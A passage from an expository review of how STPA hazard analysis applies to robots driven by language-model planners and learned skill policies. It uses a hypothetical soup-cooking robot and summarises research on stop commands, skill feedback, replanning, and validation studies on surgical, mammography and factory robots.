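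For STPA, each new style is a new control action with its own dangerous contexts, which the analyst needs to check. For example, when told to "move left", the robot in the paper tends to move left towards an object rather than simply to the left. This helps it finish tasks, but a planner might give the same command to move a hot pan away from someone's hand, and the robot could move the pan towards another person's cup if that were the nearest object on the left. Chen and colleagues measured success and progress but did not count unsafe movements.

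Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a successor to π0.5 that accepts subtasks, which can change during the task, generated pictures of what the scene should look like next, and labels for speed and quality. They acknowledge that a model will often ignore language if its training data always show the same behavior in a scene. They tested this by telling the robot to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin. In another test, they told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data for that task only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The new model did significantly better than its predecessors on both tests. Jiang and colleagues found high failure rates in models fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks, so those rates may not apply to a broadly trained model like this one.

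Developers can also steer an existing policy without retraining it. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a target from a mouse click, a vision-language model or direction keys to push the movement in a chosen direction while the policy generates it, much like the braking guidance. Steering changes which learned motions the policy picks but adds no new ones. If the policy never learned to carry a pan around a person, steering may not produce that detour.

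### Orders to stop

*Stop* may be the planner's most important safety command, but typical training covers it less well than any other. Demonstrations pair every image and instruction with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six models an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had asked for. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Further training on examples of holding still stopped the models from completing unrequested tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but it didn't reliably keep the arm still. The models also still started moving when the instruction described something impossible. A lost or garbled message therefore can't be relied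 on to keep the soup robot still, and *Emergency stop* is right to bypass the skill.

Stopping a task halfway is harder for a skill policy than not starting it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a second policy they had trained not to do it. Some of these second policies left a stove off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding.

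Their remedy is to train the policy to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it is at every stage of the forbidden task. Completion after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or other physical incidents, and the robot kept most of its success on permitted tasks. But they applied the method only where they had first checked that holding still was safe, which it would not be if the arm were holding a pan above a lit burner. Training also builds the ban into the policy, so the planner can't impose it when a child walks in and lift it a minute later.

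Liu and colleagues count dropped objects, but most of the other robot experiments measure only which object the robot chose or whether it finished. None of these experiments tests a live *Stop* sent from a planner to a moving skill in a scene with no visible reason to stop. To test this on the soup robot, a team could start *Pour soup* many times from the same state, send *Stop* halfway through the pour in half of the runs, and measure how long the arm kept moving, how much soup spilled and where the pan ended up. The usual success rate would be misleading because a robot that obeyed would leave the bowl half empty and be counted as failing.

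## What skills report back to the planner, and what the reports change

If a planner's *Stop* command has no effect, the planner can respond only if it receives evidence that the arm is still moving. The first well-known robots with language-model planners gave the planner almost no such evidence. Developers have been adding it since 2022, mostly by giving the planner camera images and much less often by having the skills report their own status.

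### From SayCan to Inner Monologue

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a Google system that fetched and moved things in an office kitchen. Its language model chose from a fixed list of skills. For each skill, the system multiplied two estimates:

score = p(skill's name | instruction, names of earlier skills) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

The language model supplied the first factor, which measured how well the skill's name continued the plan so far. The second came from a value function, a network that estimated from the camera image how likely the skill was to succeed. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added its name to the plan, and repeated this until the highest-scoring option was "done".

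SayCan added each skill's name to the plan whether or not the skill had worked. If the hand missed a can, the plan still contained "pick up the coke can", so bringing the can to the person looked like a natural next step. The value function gave some protection because it used a new image each time, but it estimated whether a skill could work without checking whether the last one had. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the planner might lack the feedback it needs after a failure. In a test with drawers, the planner chose the right steps for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

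*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text reports to the language model's prompt. The reports covered whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view, and how people answered the robot's questions. For the kitchen tests, the researchers added the first two kinds of report to SayCan. In some runs, a person deliberately made skills fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
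|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Moving objects between places, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Moving objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving objects between places, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All 120 runs** | **30.8%** | **48.7%** | **60.4%** |

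Some cells may rest on as few as eight or nine runs, so the totals are more reliable than the individual rows. The success reports alone raised the total by about 18 percentage points, and a trained classifier produced them without human help. People provided the object reports, so the last column shows how much an almost perfect description of the scene would help. Huang and colleagues also tried two automatic object detectors on ten kitchen episodes. One missed 28% of the objects, and the other missed fewer, but about 60% of its detections were wrong.

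The success classifier compared images from before and after a skill and estimated whether the named skill had worked. To reduce false successes, a second model used the same two images to pick, from all the skills, the one that best explained the change. The robot reported success only if the classifier estimated that the skill had worked and the second model picked the skill that the planner had ordered.

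A true report about the last step can still leave the planner with an outdated process model, because a later step may undo an earlier one. In a simulated version with blocks, the robot sometimes knocked over its own half-built tower. It stacked all the blocks in 10% of 50 trials with reports on the last step, and in 26% with a list of every goal currently met. The setup with the list also let the language model reason in writing, so the list may not account for the whole difference. The soup robot's separate list of continuing effects guards against the same problem.

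### What current planners receive

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) pairs a planner with a skill policy of nearly the same design. The planner turns a request such as "make me a vegetarian sandwich" into short commands, and it runs again every second, or immediately when the user speaks. It receives the camera images and the user's words. The skill policy receives the images and the positions of the joints and gripper, which the planner does not get.

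In Hi Robot, the skill policy sends the planner no message when a skill ends. The planner chooses a new command from the latest images every second. This is frequent enough for ordinary work, because skills in the training data usually last one to three seconds. But a danger that appears just after a check can go undetected for almost a second, and the soup robot had only half a second to react when a person stepped into the pan's path. Shi and colleagues suggest future work on giving the planner better information about how well the skill policy completes each command.

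In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a tool and decides from its own observations when each step has succeeded. The VLA can write short notes on its next movements. In one run, a bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near the left, and the VLA's next note was to pick it up with the left hand. The VLA had responded to the drop within its own control loop. The paper doesn't specify whether such notes reach the planner. If they don't, the planner might still record the bottle as being in the right hand.

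The boundary between planner and skill is less clear in π0.5. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes π0.5 as first predicting a subtask in words and then generating movements to match, and adds a separate planner that keeps a written record of the task. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents VINE, whose planner compares possible plans before the robot moves.

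The table compares four of these systems against the five reports that the soup robot's planner needs. "Undocumented" means the developers' account of how the planner and skills work together does not mention such a report, though the system may still have one.

| | Shi and colleagues | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | Park and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner receives | Images and the user's words | Images, the user's words and results from digital tools | The starting scene and the instruction | Images, joint positions and its own written memory |
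| How often | Every second, or when the user speaks | Undocumented | Once, before the robot moves | After each batch of 30 actions |
| Evidence of completion | Images only | The planner's own judgment from images | A "done" signal from the skill, which moves the robot to the next step | The planner's judgment, which it writes into memory |
| State after an abort | Images only | Images only | Undocumented | Memory can record a failed grasp |
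| Continuing effects | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Memory lists completed steps; lasting effects undocumented |
| Refusal or alteration | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Interrupting warnings | Only the user can trigger an early check | Undocumented | An optional monitor switches plans when the skill's movements become uncertain | Undocumented |

Evidence of completion is the best covered of the five, though in three of the four systems the planner gets it by observing the scene rather than from the skill. The documentation for the four systems doesn't describe a way for a skill to refuse a command and give the reason.

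*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes part of such a route. A "decision gate" would screen each plan and make the planner try again if the plan was rejected. An "action gate" would then correct dangerous movement commands before they reached the motors. The paper's diagram has an arrow back to the planner for rejected plans but none for corrected commands, so the planner would receive no report of the corrections.

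### Replanning after a failure

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a planner gains from feedback. A robot arm sorted cubes, fruit and household objects under rules about where each object belonged and which to move first. The researchers tested all 12 combinations of four tasks and three vision-language models, with 50 starting arrangements of each task.

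The first experiment compared a planner that planned once with one that could replan if a step failed. In all 12 combinations, replanning helped the robot put every object in its place. The gains averaged 21.7%, and seven were statistically significant. Replanning didn't clearly help the planner follow the rules, probably because breaking a rule didn't make a step fail and so produced no report.

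The failure report in this experiment resembles a refusal, because the conventional program that moved the arm rejected any path on which the arm would hit something. The planner was then told only that the step had failed, and was prompted to work out why. An explicit reason might have helped more, but the study didn't test one.

Replanning more often made less difference. Planners that reconsidered after every two actions had the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were significant. Wang and colleagues point out that each new plan can correct an error or introduce one. They also left out scenes in which anything moved by itself, because such scenes would favor frequent replanning. The result therefore doesn't justify checking the soup robot's kitchen less often, since somebody may take the bowl at any time.

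The largest effect came from giving the planner its previous plan with a note on whether each step had worked. Completion was higher with this information in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average, and 13 of those differences were significant. In some cases the planner almost never finished without it. The planner always received the old plan and the notes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing each one separately would show this.

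Planners that received the old plan introduced fewer new rule violations, but they also tended to correct fewer of those it already contained.

### Learning from failures before the task

Park and colleagues used recordings of failed robot attempts, which developers usually discard, to train VINE's planner. The planner builds a tree of possible steps and predicted results, estimates for each branch the chance of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable failure, and selects the best branch. In simulation, the failure recordings and the estimates learned from them raised the success rate from 50.0% to 61.1% for inserting plugs and from 66.3% to 75.2% for packing a drawer, compared with a tree search that used only successes.

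Like SayCan's value function, these estimates help a planner avoid a step that is likely to fail, but they can't show that a step has just failed. During the task, VINE depends on the skill's "done" signal. Park and colleagues trained the skill layer, including that signal, only on successful demonstrations, so the training data had no examples of a movement that looks finished when the plug is only resting against the socket.

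Replanning from scratch would also be slow. In the plug test, the version that considered three options at each step had a latency of 28.4 seconds. An optional monitor avoids this delay by reusing the tree the planner has already built. When the skill's predicted movements start to vary widely, the monitor lowers the score of the current branch and switches to the next best one. In one run, the robot stopped pushing a box aside in the drawer and lifted it onto the table instead. On unfamiliar versions of the drawer task, the monitor raised success from 67.5% to 74.0%.

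A similar arrangement could help the soup robot. If its planner had chosen a clear place for the pan before the robot lifted it, the robot could abort by switching to that fallback, without a new plan. The trigger is less convincing as a safety warning. It measures how uncertain the skill's movements are, so a skill that confidently carried the pan towards a child would not set it off. The researchers also had to set its sensitivity by hand for each task.

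### A written memory and the radio that stayed off

The planner that Xu and colleagues added to π0.5 rewrites a short memory each time it looks at the scene. An entry might record that the robot has moved to the radio and will pick it up next. When that step is complete, the planner shortens the entry and adds the next step. The memory matters because one image can fit several stages of a task. For example, a radio in the gripper looks much the same before and after the robot presses the button.

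In one trial without the memory, the robot picked up the radio and moved on to putting it down without pressing the button, whereas with the memory the button press stayed on the list of steps. Average success over the stages of a task rose from 30.0% to 40.0% for the radio and from 41.7% to 63.9% for sorting a package. On a real robot that placed a block on a plate, it rose from 62.5% to 66.3%, which comes from one more success in 20 trials. After some failed grasps, the memory recorded that the block was not secure, and the planner ordered the gripper to open and try again, although nobody had programmed this recovery.

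In the radio task, the robot with memory pressed the button in 10% of trials but put the radio back on the table in 20%, so in some trials it reached the last stage with the radio still off. The memory may have recorded a press that had not worked, or the planner may have moved on despite a correct entry, and these faults would need different repairs. Xu and colleagues don't report what the memory contained in those trials.

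A false entry in the planner's memory is plausible because of how the training labels were made. People marked when each skill began and ended in recordings by experts, and a vision-language model used those times to write the target memories. Button presses in these recordings nearly always work, so the planner had little chance to learn what a failed press looks like. Xu and colleagues call for more recordings of failures and recoveries.

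### False successes and false alarms

A planner that receives no report at all may at least check the scene before going on. A false report of success is often worse because it removes the reason to check. How often this happens depends on both the detector and the skill. Suppose the planner repeats a step until the detector reports success. The share of accepted steps that have in fact failed is

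F = (1 − s) × m / [(1 − s) × m + s × (1 − f)]

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, m is the miss rate (the share of failed attempts that the detector reports as successes), and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of successful attempts that it reports as failures).

A detector that is acceptable for a reliable skill can be useless for an unreliable one. Suppose a hypothetical detector misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes as failures. If the skill works nine times out of ten, about 1.2% of the steps the detector accepts will have failed. If the skill works half the time, as grasping roughly did in the test with the block, that rises to 9.5%. Over the six skills in the soup robot's plan, the chance of accepting at least one failed step would be about 7% in the first case and 45% in the second.

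The formula assumes that errors are independent across attempts, but they may not be. If a pot hides the burner from the camera, the detector will probably make the same mistake every time the robot tries the knob.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how often failures occurred because the planner ended a step too early or too late, but it doesn't separate the two errors. In eight long tasks on two types of robot, such failures made up 4% of outcomes with the paper's specialized planner and 6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Wrong plans caused more failures with both planners, at 9% of outcomes with the specialized one and 25.5% with the general one.

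The 4% is hard to interpret. The paper labels it a rate for subtasks but also describes it as covering whole evaluations. If it applies to each subtask, a task with nine steps would have about a 31% chance of at least one mistimed ending. The 4% also combines late endings with early ones, which are usually more dangerous.

False alarms can also cause harm. Huang and colleagues note that they lead to extra attempts, which is fine for picking up a can. But if a detector wrongly reports that *Pour soup* has failed, the extra attempt pours more hot soup into a full bowl. A safety engineer needs the rates of both false alarms and missed failures for each skill. Some skills also need a rule that the planner must check the current state before it repeats anything.

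### True reports that the planner disregards

Some planners receive correct information and act against it. In the *Inner Monologue* experiments, the language model sometimes ignored its reports and proposed skills for objects that were not there. Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the planner for their robots. Although its images included views from wrist cameras, GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was still holding another, a command that would make the soup robot drop its pan.

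In Thomas's scheme, a missing or false report is a class 2 cause and a disregarded one is class 1. The distinction matters because developers may respond to both by adding more feedback, which would not help a planner that already ignores the feedback in its prompt. Training the planner may help. The planner that Shi and colleagues trained on robot data chose commands that fitted the request and the scene more often than GPT-4o did, by over 40 percentage points on average. A current general-purpose model would probably do better than GPT-4o.

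For the most dangerous cases, the report can also go to a simpler program that the planner can't overrule. Kim and colleagues argue for separating safety checks from the large models in this way, so that an unreliable model can't weaken the checks. They present a design but no test results, so the benefit remains to be measured. On the soup robot, the program could block *Fetch bowl* while the gripper holds a pan, but it would have to report the refusal to the planner.

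### Whether a camera is enough

Most of these systems rely on the planner's own view of the scene, which has advantages over relying on reports from skills. A skill that stops because it wrongly detects a secure grasp is likely to report success because of the same error. A camera gives the planner evidence that doesn't depend on the skill's detection. It also shows events that no skill would report, such as a person taking the bowl, and developers don't have to design a new message for each skill.

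However, a camera view can miss what the planner needs, and a judgment based on it can arrive too late. In one task in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, putting a pack of biscuits on a shelf beside a blue bowl, no single camera view was enough to judge success. Gao and colleagues add that the robot's own arm can block the view as it reaches for an object, which is often when the planner most needs a view of it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also tested success detection with realistic delays, running the model five times a second and using its latest available answer for each frame. Many models were so slow that their answers were out of date on arrival.

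Even a clear image may not give the planner precise enough information. Wang and colleagues had to supply every object's coordinates as text, because the models in their study could not estimate positions well enough from images alone.

Other facts don't appear in an ordinary image, and Gao and colleagues list among them an object's mass, its friction and whether it is in firm contact with something. In one of the *Inner Monologue* demonstrations, the robot tried to lift a purple block that the researchers had deliberately made too heavy. After a person typed that the block was too heavy, the planner looked for a lighter one. A force sensor in the wrist could have supplied the same report. In that project's tests with a real tabletop arm, the depth camera was too imprecise, so the arm slowly lowered its hand until it measured a contact force of 5 newtons. The skill used that measurement to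 stop, but the planner received only an image-based judgment of whether the skill had succeeded.

Heat can also be hard to see. A pan that has just come off the burner can look the same as a cold one, though steam may suggest that it is hot. A thermal camera, a temperature sensor in the gripper, or a record of how long the burner had been on would help.

Some of the missing information would be easy to add because the skill layer already has it. The soup robot's skills receive the width of the gripper and the force at the wrist. Together, these could show that the robot is still carrying about a kilogram, even when the pan is outside the image. They wouldn't show whether the pan was level, and the camera is better for that.

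Using both sources also helps the planner detect errors, because if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if both depend on the same assumption. Suppose the fingers slip on the knob and a draft then blows out the flame. The skill reports "done" and the camera shows no flame, but on a hob without an automatic cut-off, unburned gas keeps flowing. Only a measurement of the gas would show the planner that the burner was still open.

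## How reliably STPA finds hazards

The analysis of the soup robot found five reports that its planner lacked, but it couldn't show how many hazards it had missed. To find that out, researchers have to compare an STPA with an outside source, such as a second method or a real machine. Three studies of robots have done this, but none had a complete list of the robot's hazards, so they show what STPA found more clearly than what it missed.

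### Two methods on a mammography robot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* concerns MammoBot, a research robot with two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is for people with little upper-body strength, whom staff can't support by hand because of the radiation. The researchers wrote 19 requirements for the robot, then revised them using two hazard analyses.

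The researchers began with Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). For each step of the workflow, SHARD analysts ask what would follow if it didn't happen, happened when it shouldn't, came early, came late, or had a wrong value. The researchers then applied STPA, but only to unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient, because SHARD had already covered technical faults.

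The paper credits each change to one method or both:

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 original requirements, all revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 new requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **7** |

The requirements credited only to STPA mostly concern information passed between people and the robot. For example, the robot must show which checks are pending and why it is waiting. It must also mark its judgment of the patient's posture as provisional until confirmed, and make clear whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to move to the next stage. SHARD alone led to a stop request that nothing can bypass, a lock on remote control during the X-ray, and a rule that no single action by a user can start a dangerous step.

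The two methods were used for different purposes, so SHARD's higher total doesn't make it the better one. The paper concludes that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That may be true, but the researchers never applied STPA to the robot's own controllers, so nobody knows how many of SHARD's findings it would have repeated. The table's division of credit between the methods is also approximate. For example, it credits SHARD alone with the new requirement for a waiting period after the patient changes posture, although the discussion of STPA recommends one too.

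Applying STPA only to people may have left a gap. Under one requirement, the arms automatically become less rigid after the X-ray, and under another they do so after a fault, before anybody intervenes. The patient may be leaning on the arms then, while the radiographer is still out of reach. As written, neither requires the robot to wait for a helper. An analyst who applied the four types of unsafe control action to the command "reduce rigidity" would probably have asked about this situation.

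### Injecting faults into a surgical robot

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), including Leveson, checked an STPA against a working robot in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*. The robot, RAVEN II, is a research machine that a surgeon operates from a console. Its software turns the surgeon's movements into motor commands and sends a regular signal to a separate safety processor, which applies the brakes if the signal stops.

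The researchers used the causes from their STPA to decide where to inject faults. They altered values inside the running software, for instance by replacing a motor command with a constant, and simulated 45 scenarios in 2,146 runs. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it recorded the result.

Other faults got past the safety mechanisms. In six scenarios, the arms moved to the wrong place or at the wrong speed. Some of these movements were violent enough to break the cables in the arms, and each cable took almost an hour to repair. In 17 scenarios, mostly involving communication between the software and the hardware, the robot stopped responding, wouldn't start or became unavailable. The safety mechanisms did better against false console inputs and errors in the control algorithm, where they forced an emergency stop in 9 of 23 scenarios. Six of the 23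 caused unintended movement, a collision or damage, and seven were harmless. (That leaves one scenario unexplained.)

One result shows how acting on a wrong process model can make the model true. The software received a false message that the safety processor was in emergency stop, so it entered emergency stop itself and stopped sending its regular signal. The processor then applied the brakes, which stopped the robot. During an operation, this is itself a hazard because the surgeon loses control of instruments inside the patient.

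The study also confirmed that the safety processor in the robot as built received no feedback from the motors or brakes, although the original specification called for it to monitor both.

Alemzadeh and colleagues matched their scenarios to two incidents with the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot. In 2011, an instrument moved in a way the surgeon didn't intend and caused a small bleed. In 2012, a surgeon lost control of the arms three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas, and the team had to finish with open surgery. These matches are weak evidence that STPA predicts accidents, because the researchers had reviewed almost 1,500 incident reports before they chose which accidents and hazards to analyze.

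Fault injection can show that a listed cause is dangerous, but it can't find causes missing from the list. Most of the injected faults were corrupted values and messages, which an FMEA might also have included. The tests provide little evidence for STPA's distinctive claim, that it can find the causes of accidents in which nothing breaks. The best evidence for that claim came unintentionally, when one of the team's fault-injection tools slowed the robot's control loop, which has to finish within a millisecond. The delay alone made the instruments vibrate.

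### A comparison on a factory floor

In *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, Peper (2017) compared STPA with the risk assessment that the US robotics industry recommends. The thesis covers a new production process at an aerospace manufacturer. Automated guided vehicles move a large product carrier to a robot cell, and workers steer the vehicles for part of the way.

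In the standard assessment, a team lists every task and the hazards in each. It rates each hazard by severity, exposure and how easily a worker could avoid it, then adds protective measures until the rating is acceptable. The company's team listed 500 hazards in 53 tasks and attributed more than 70 of these hazards to unexpected movement. The remedies for one of them included "standing clear of movement", but Peper questions how a worker could stand clear of something that moves unexpectedly.

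The STPA team looked for reasons why a vehicle would move towards somebody. It found that a worker could switch off the safety scanners to get a job done and leave them off. The next operator would rely on scanners that were off, because nothing on the vehicle showed their status. The team also found that the motors gave the drive controller no force feedback, so a vehicle that hit something the scanners had missed would keep pushing. It recommended a light or tone to show that the scanners were off, and considered force feedback that would stop the vehicle on contact.

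| | Standard assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | About 1,000 person-hours | About 300 person-hours |
| Remedies that remove the hazard by design | 4% | 14% |
| Engineering controls, such as guards and interlocks | 34% | 57% |
| Administrative controls, such as training and warnings | 62% | 29% |

Safety engineers prefer the remedies higher in this table because they depend less on people remembering what to do. By that measure, STPA did much better, but the percentages are based on different counts. For the standard assessment, Peper counted every measure against every hazard, so "training and procedures" could count many times. The STPA figures cover recommended changes to the system as a whole.

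Part of the time saved may come from how the teams organized the work. The standard assessment took five days of group meetings, and many people sat through discussions where they weren't needed. The STPA facilitator met the experts mostly one at a time over three weeks. The STPA team also started months later and may have shared some members with the earlier team, although Peper tried to keep the overlap small. But a company expert led the standard assessment and a newly trained employee led the STPA, which should have favored the standard method.

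Peper also judged the results, using criteria drawn up with the company. Several of these criteria, such as whether an analysis covers software interactions and the role of management, match what STPA was designed to do. Peper compared two sets of documents and didn't include injuries after the equipment went into use.

### What a count of hazards can show

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to the same three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system). STPA produced a wider variety of software safety requirements than the other two methods, but it took longer for people with little or no experience.

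The longer time seems to contradict Peper's result, but the factory's analysts were experts on their own parts of the system, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with different methods. They also measured software safety requirements, which suits STPA. A count of worn parts or broken wires might have favored FMEA.

A team can also raise its hazard count by splitting one hazard into several, such as by replacing "hot liquid near a person" with separate entries for soup, tea and coffee. A pinched finger adds as much to the count as a death. Most importantly, the count doesn't show what fraction of the hazards the team found, so a list of 50 could be nearly complete or only half complete.

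Two teams that work separately can estimate how many hazards both have missed. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations:

N ≈ (a × b) / c

Here a and b are the numbers of hazards the two teams find, c is the number both find, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards, which gives an estimated total of 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are missing.

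The mammography figures can't be used to estimate the total this way. They would give 40 requirements, of which the researchers had found 27, but the overlap was small partly because the researchers had set up the second analysis to leave out what the first had covered. Even with independent teams, the estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when both teams use the same method and diagram.

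### An audit against the SAE standard

A poor result may also come from doing STPA badly. SAE International published J3307, its standard for STPA, in March 2025. It sets out the steps and tasks of an STPA, their order, and the documents a team should produce. A customer can cite it in a contract.

The government project that Thomas and Young audited had spent several years applying STPA to an information system where errors could have serious consequences. The project wasn't producing what its sponsor expected, and the sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors examined the team's diagrams, hazards, unsafe control actions, scenarios and constraints, interviewed the people involved, and scored 70 items from 0 to 3. Of these, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, and two didn't apply, for a total of 12 points out of a possible 204.

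Thomas and Young describe the engineers as talented and blame the team's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training in STPA, and a plan for reviews and participation. They recommend two to five days of teaching, a facilitator for the first project, and regular reviews, with certified practitioners for the most consequential systems. They also warn that long spreadsheets aren't enough and that a team has to present its most important findings to the people who can act on them.

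The auditors acknowledge that J3307 didn't exist until March 2025, so the team couldn't have followed it from the start. The auditors also have an interest in the diagnosis, since Thomas helped develop STPA and teaches it, and Young works as a consultant. The audit covers a single project, so it can't show how common such failures are.

According to the auditors, people might otherwise have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". That defense is reasonable here because the team had skipped most of the method. But if every STPA with disappointing results is later judged to have been done badly, no result can count against the method. A fair test would check each analysis against J3307 before anyone knew which hazards it had missed. The standard makes such a test possible, but a high score shows only that a team followed the method, not that it found the hazards.

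### Dependence on the analyst

STPA depends on the analysts' judgment even when they follow every step. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, list subjectivity among STPA's limitations, though they add that all safety analysis methods share it. STPA's fixed steps and sentence forms make it easier for a second analyst to see what the first one considered. This helps the second analyst find errors in the written analysis, but it helps less with finding a context that nobody thought of, such as the slope in the parking example. None of the three robot studies had two separate teams apply STPA to the same system, so they didn't measure how much the results would vary between teams.

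Language models could supply contexts that a human analyst overlooks. Qi and colleagues ran an early test of this with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They compared its output with published expert analyses, stopping at the unsafe control actions. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but experts who worked with it over repeated exchanges sometimes seemed to do better than experts by themselves. STPA-specific prompts made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these results are now mainly of historical interest.

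In the tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, an ordinary program creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of UCA, and the language model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but on the same three systems with the same settings, five models averaged between 45 and 183 UCAs per system. The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself, found hazards such as a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and derived eight rules for governing the tool. Two strong models together recovered all eight rules when they analyzed the tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. In an earlier test, the fullest set of instructions sharply increased the number of rules recovered, but this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings. No human safety engineers have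 independently scored the analyses, so it is unclear whether the model that averaged 183 UCAs found more hazards or just wrote more entries.

### What the diagram leaves out

STPA directs the analyst to the commands and feedback in the control structure, so a wrong diagram can hide a hazard. On the surgical robot, an analyst who trusted the original specification would have drawn brake feedback that didn't exist. Negri's warehouse diagram left out the fleet controller. Open-ended commands and single trained networks make it even harder to include everything relevant in the diagram.

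Some dangerous connections aren't control paths, such as the vibration from the Mars Polar Lander's legs. An analyst could draw every command and signal correctly and still leave that vibration out. Step four gives the analyst a reason to look for it, but someone still has to think of the legs as a possible source.

Defenders of STPA usually reply that every method depends on some description of the system, and that STPA's diagram at least includes people, software and management. A list of the vehicle's parts would have helped the factory team little, because the scanners could be switched off without any part failing. Reviewers can also check the diagram against the real system, for example by injecting faults or asking operators what information they actually receive.

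Adding the missing controls and feedback can create new problems. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a long dispute among safety researchers about whether extra controls make a complex system safer or just more complex. They side with Leveson, who argues that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. It is better still to redesign the system so that the hazard can't occur. For the soup robot, heating the soup in a microwave would remove the lit burner, along with the gas sensor and the reports about it. The hazards of carrying hot soup would remain.

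### The absence of probabilities

Kroll and colleagues report that Leveson leaves out probabilities because nobody can model them accurately for a complex system. They add that organizations often multiply the small failure rates of separate components, get a tiny number, and ignore the risk. Peper saw a related problem in the factory, where the standard assessment required ratings of severity, exposure and avoidance. People disagreed about the ratings, and the group typically settled on one of the more optimistic ones.

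A company with 50 hazards and money to fix ten has to choose which to fix. It can rank them by severity without using probabilities, as the mammography researchers did with four levels from "high" to "annoyance". But a severity ranking doesn't distinguish a fatal accident that might happen weekly from one that might happen once in a century, and a regulator can't judge from it whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

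The argument that probabilities are unknowable is only partly convincing for robots. A team can have a robot turn a greasy knob a thousand times and count how often the fingers slip and how often the skill still reports success. But it can't use such trials to measure how often someone in a stranger's kitchen will take the bowl from the counter. STPA can help by identifying which rates matter, since without it a team might measure only how often the robot serves the soup.

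### Mistaking a finished analysis for a safe system

Kroll and colleagues support the use of STAMP but warn that an analysis is valid only within its chosen boundary. They argue that more detail within that boundary raises the risk that people will assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete. They make the same complaint about good scores on common measures of model accuracy, such as the AUC in their title.

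A period without accidents can't prove that a system is safe either, because the dangerous conditions may just not have come together yet. A safety claim therefore always depends on the assumptions behind it. For the soup robot, these include a working gas sensor on every burner and a planner that responds within about a minute when a burner is still lit. If the owner buys a new hob or the developer replaces the planner, somebody has to reopen the analysis, even if the robot has had no accidents.

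An analysis can also become a routine exercise that has no effect on the company's decisions. Even if a team writes down every UCA correctly, managers may still launch the product on the planned date. Kroll and colleagues note that appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the role as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information and real influence over decisions. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but had no power to stop it.

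A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which findings will delay a launch. For example, it could refuse to sell the soup robot until tests show that the planner detects when a burner stays lit after a failed attempt to turn it off. The safety team would then not have to argue for that requirement again a week before the launch.
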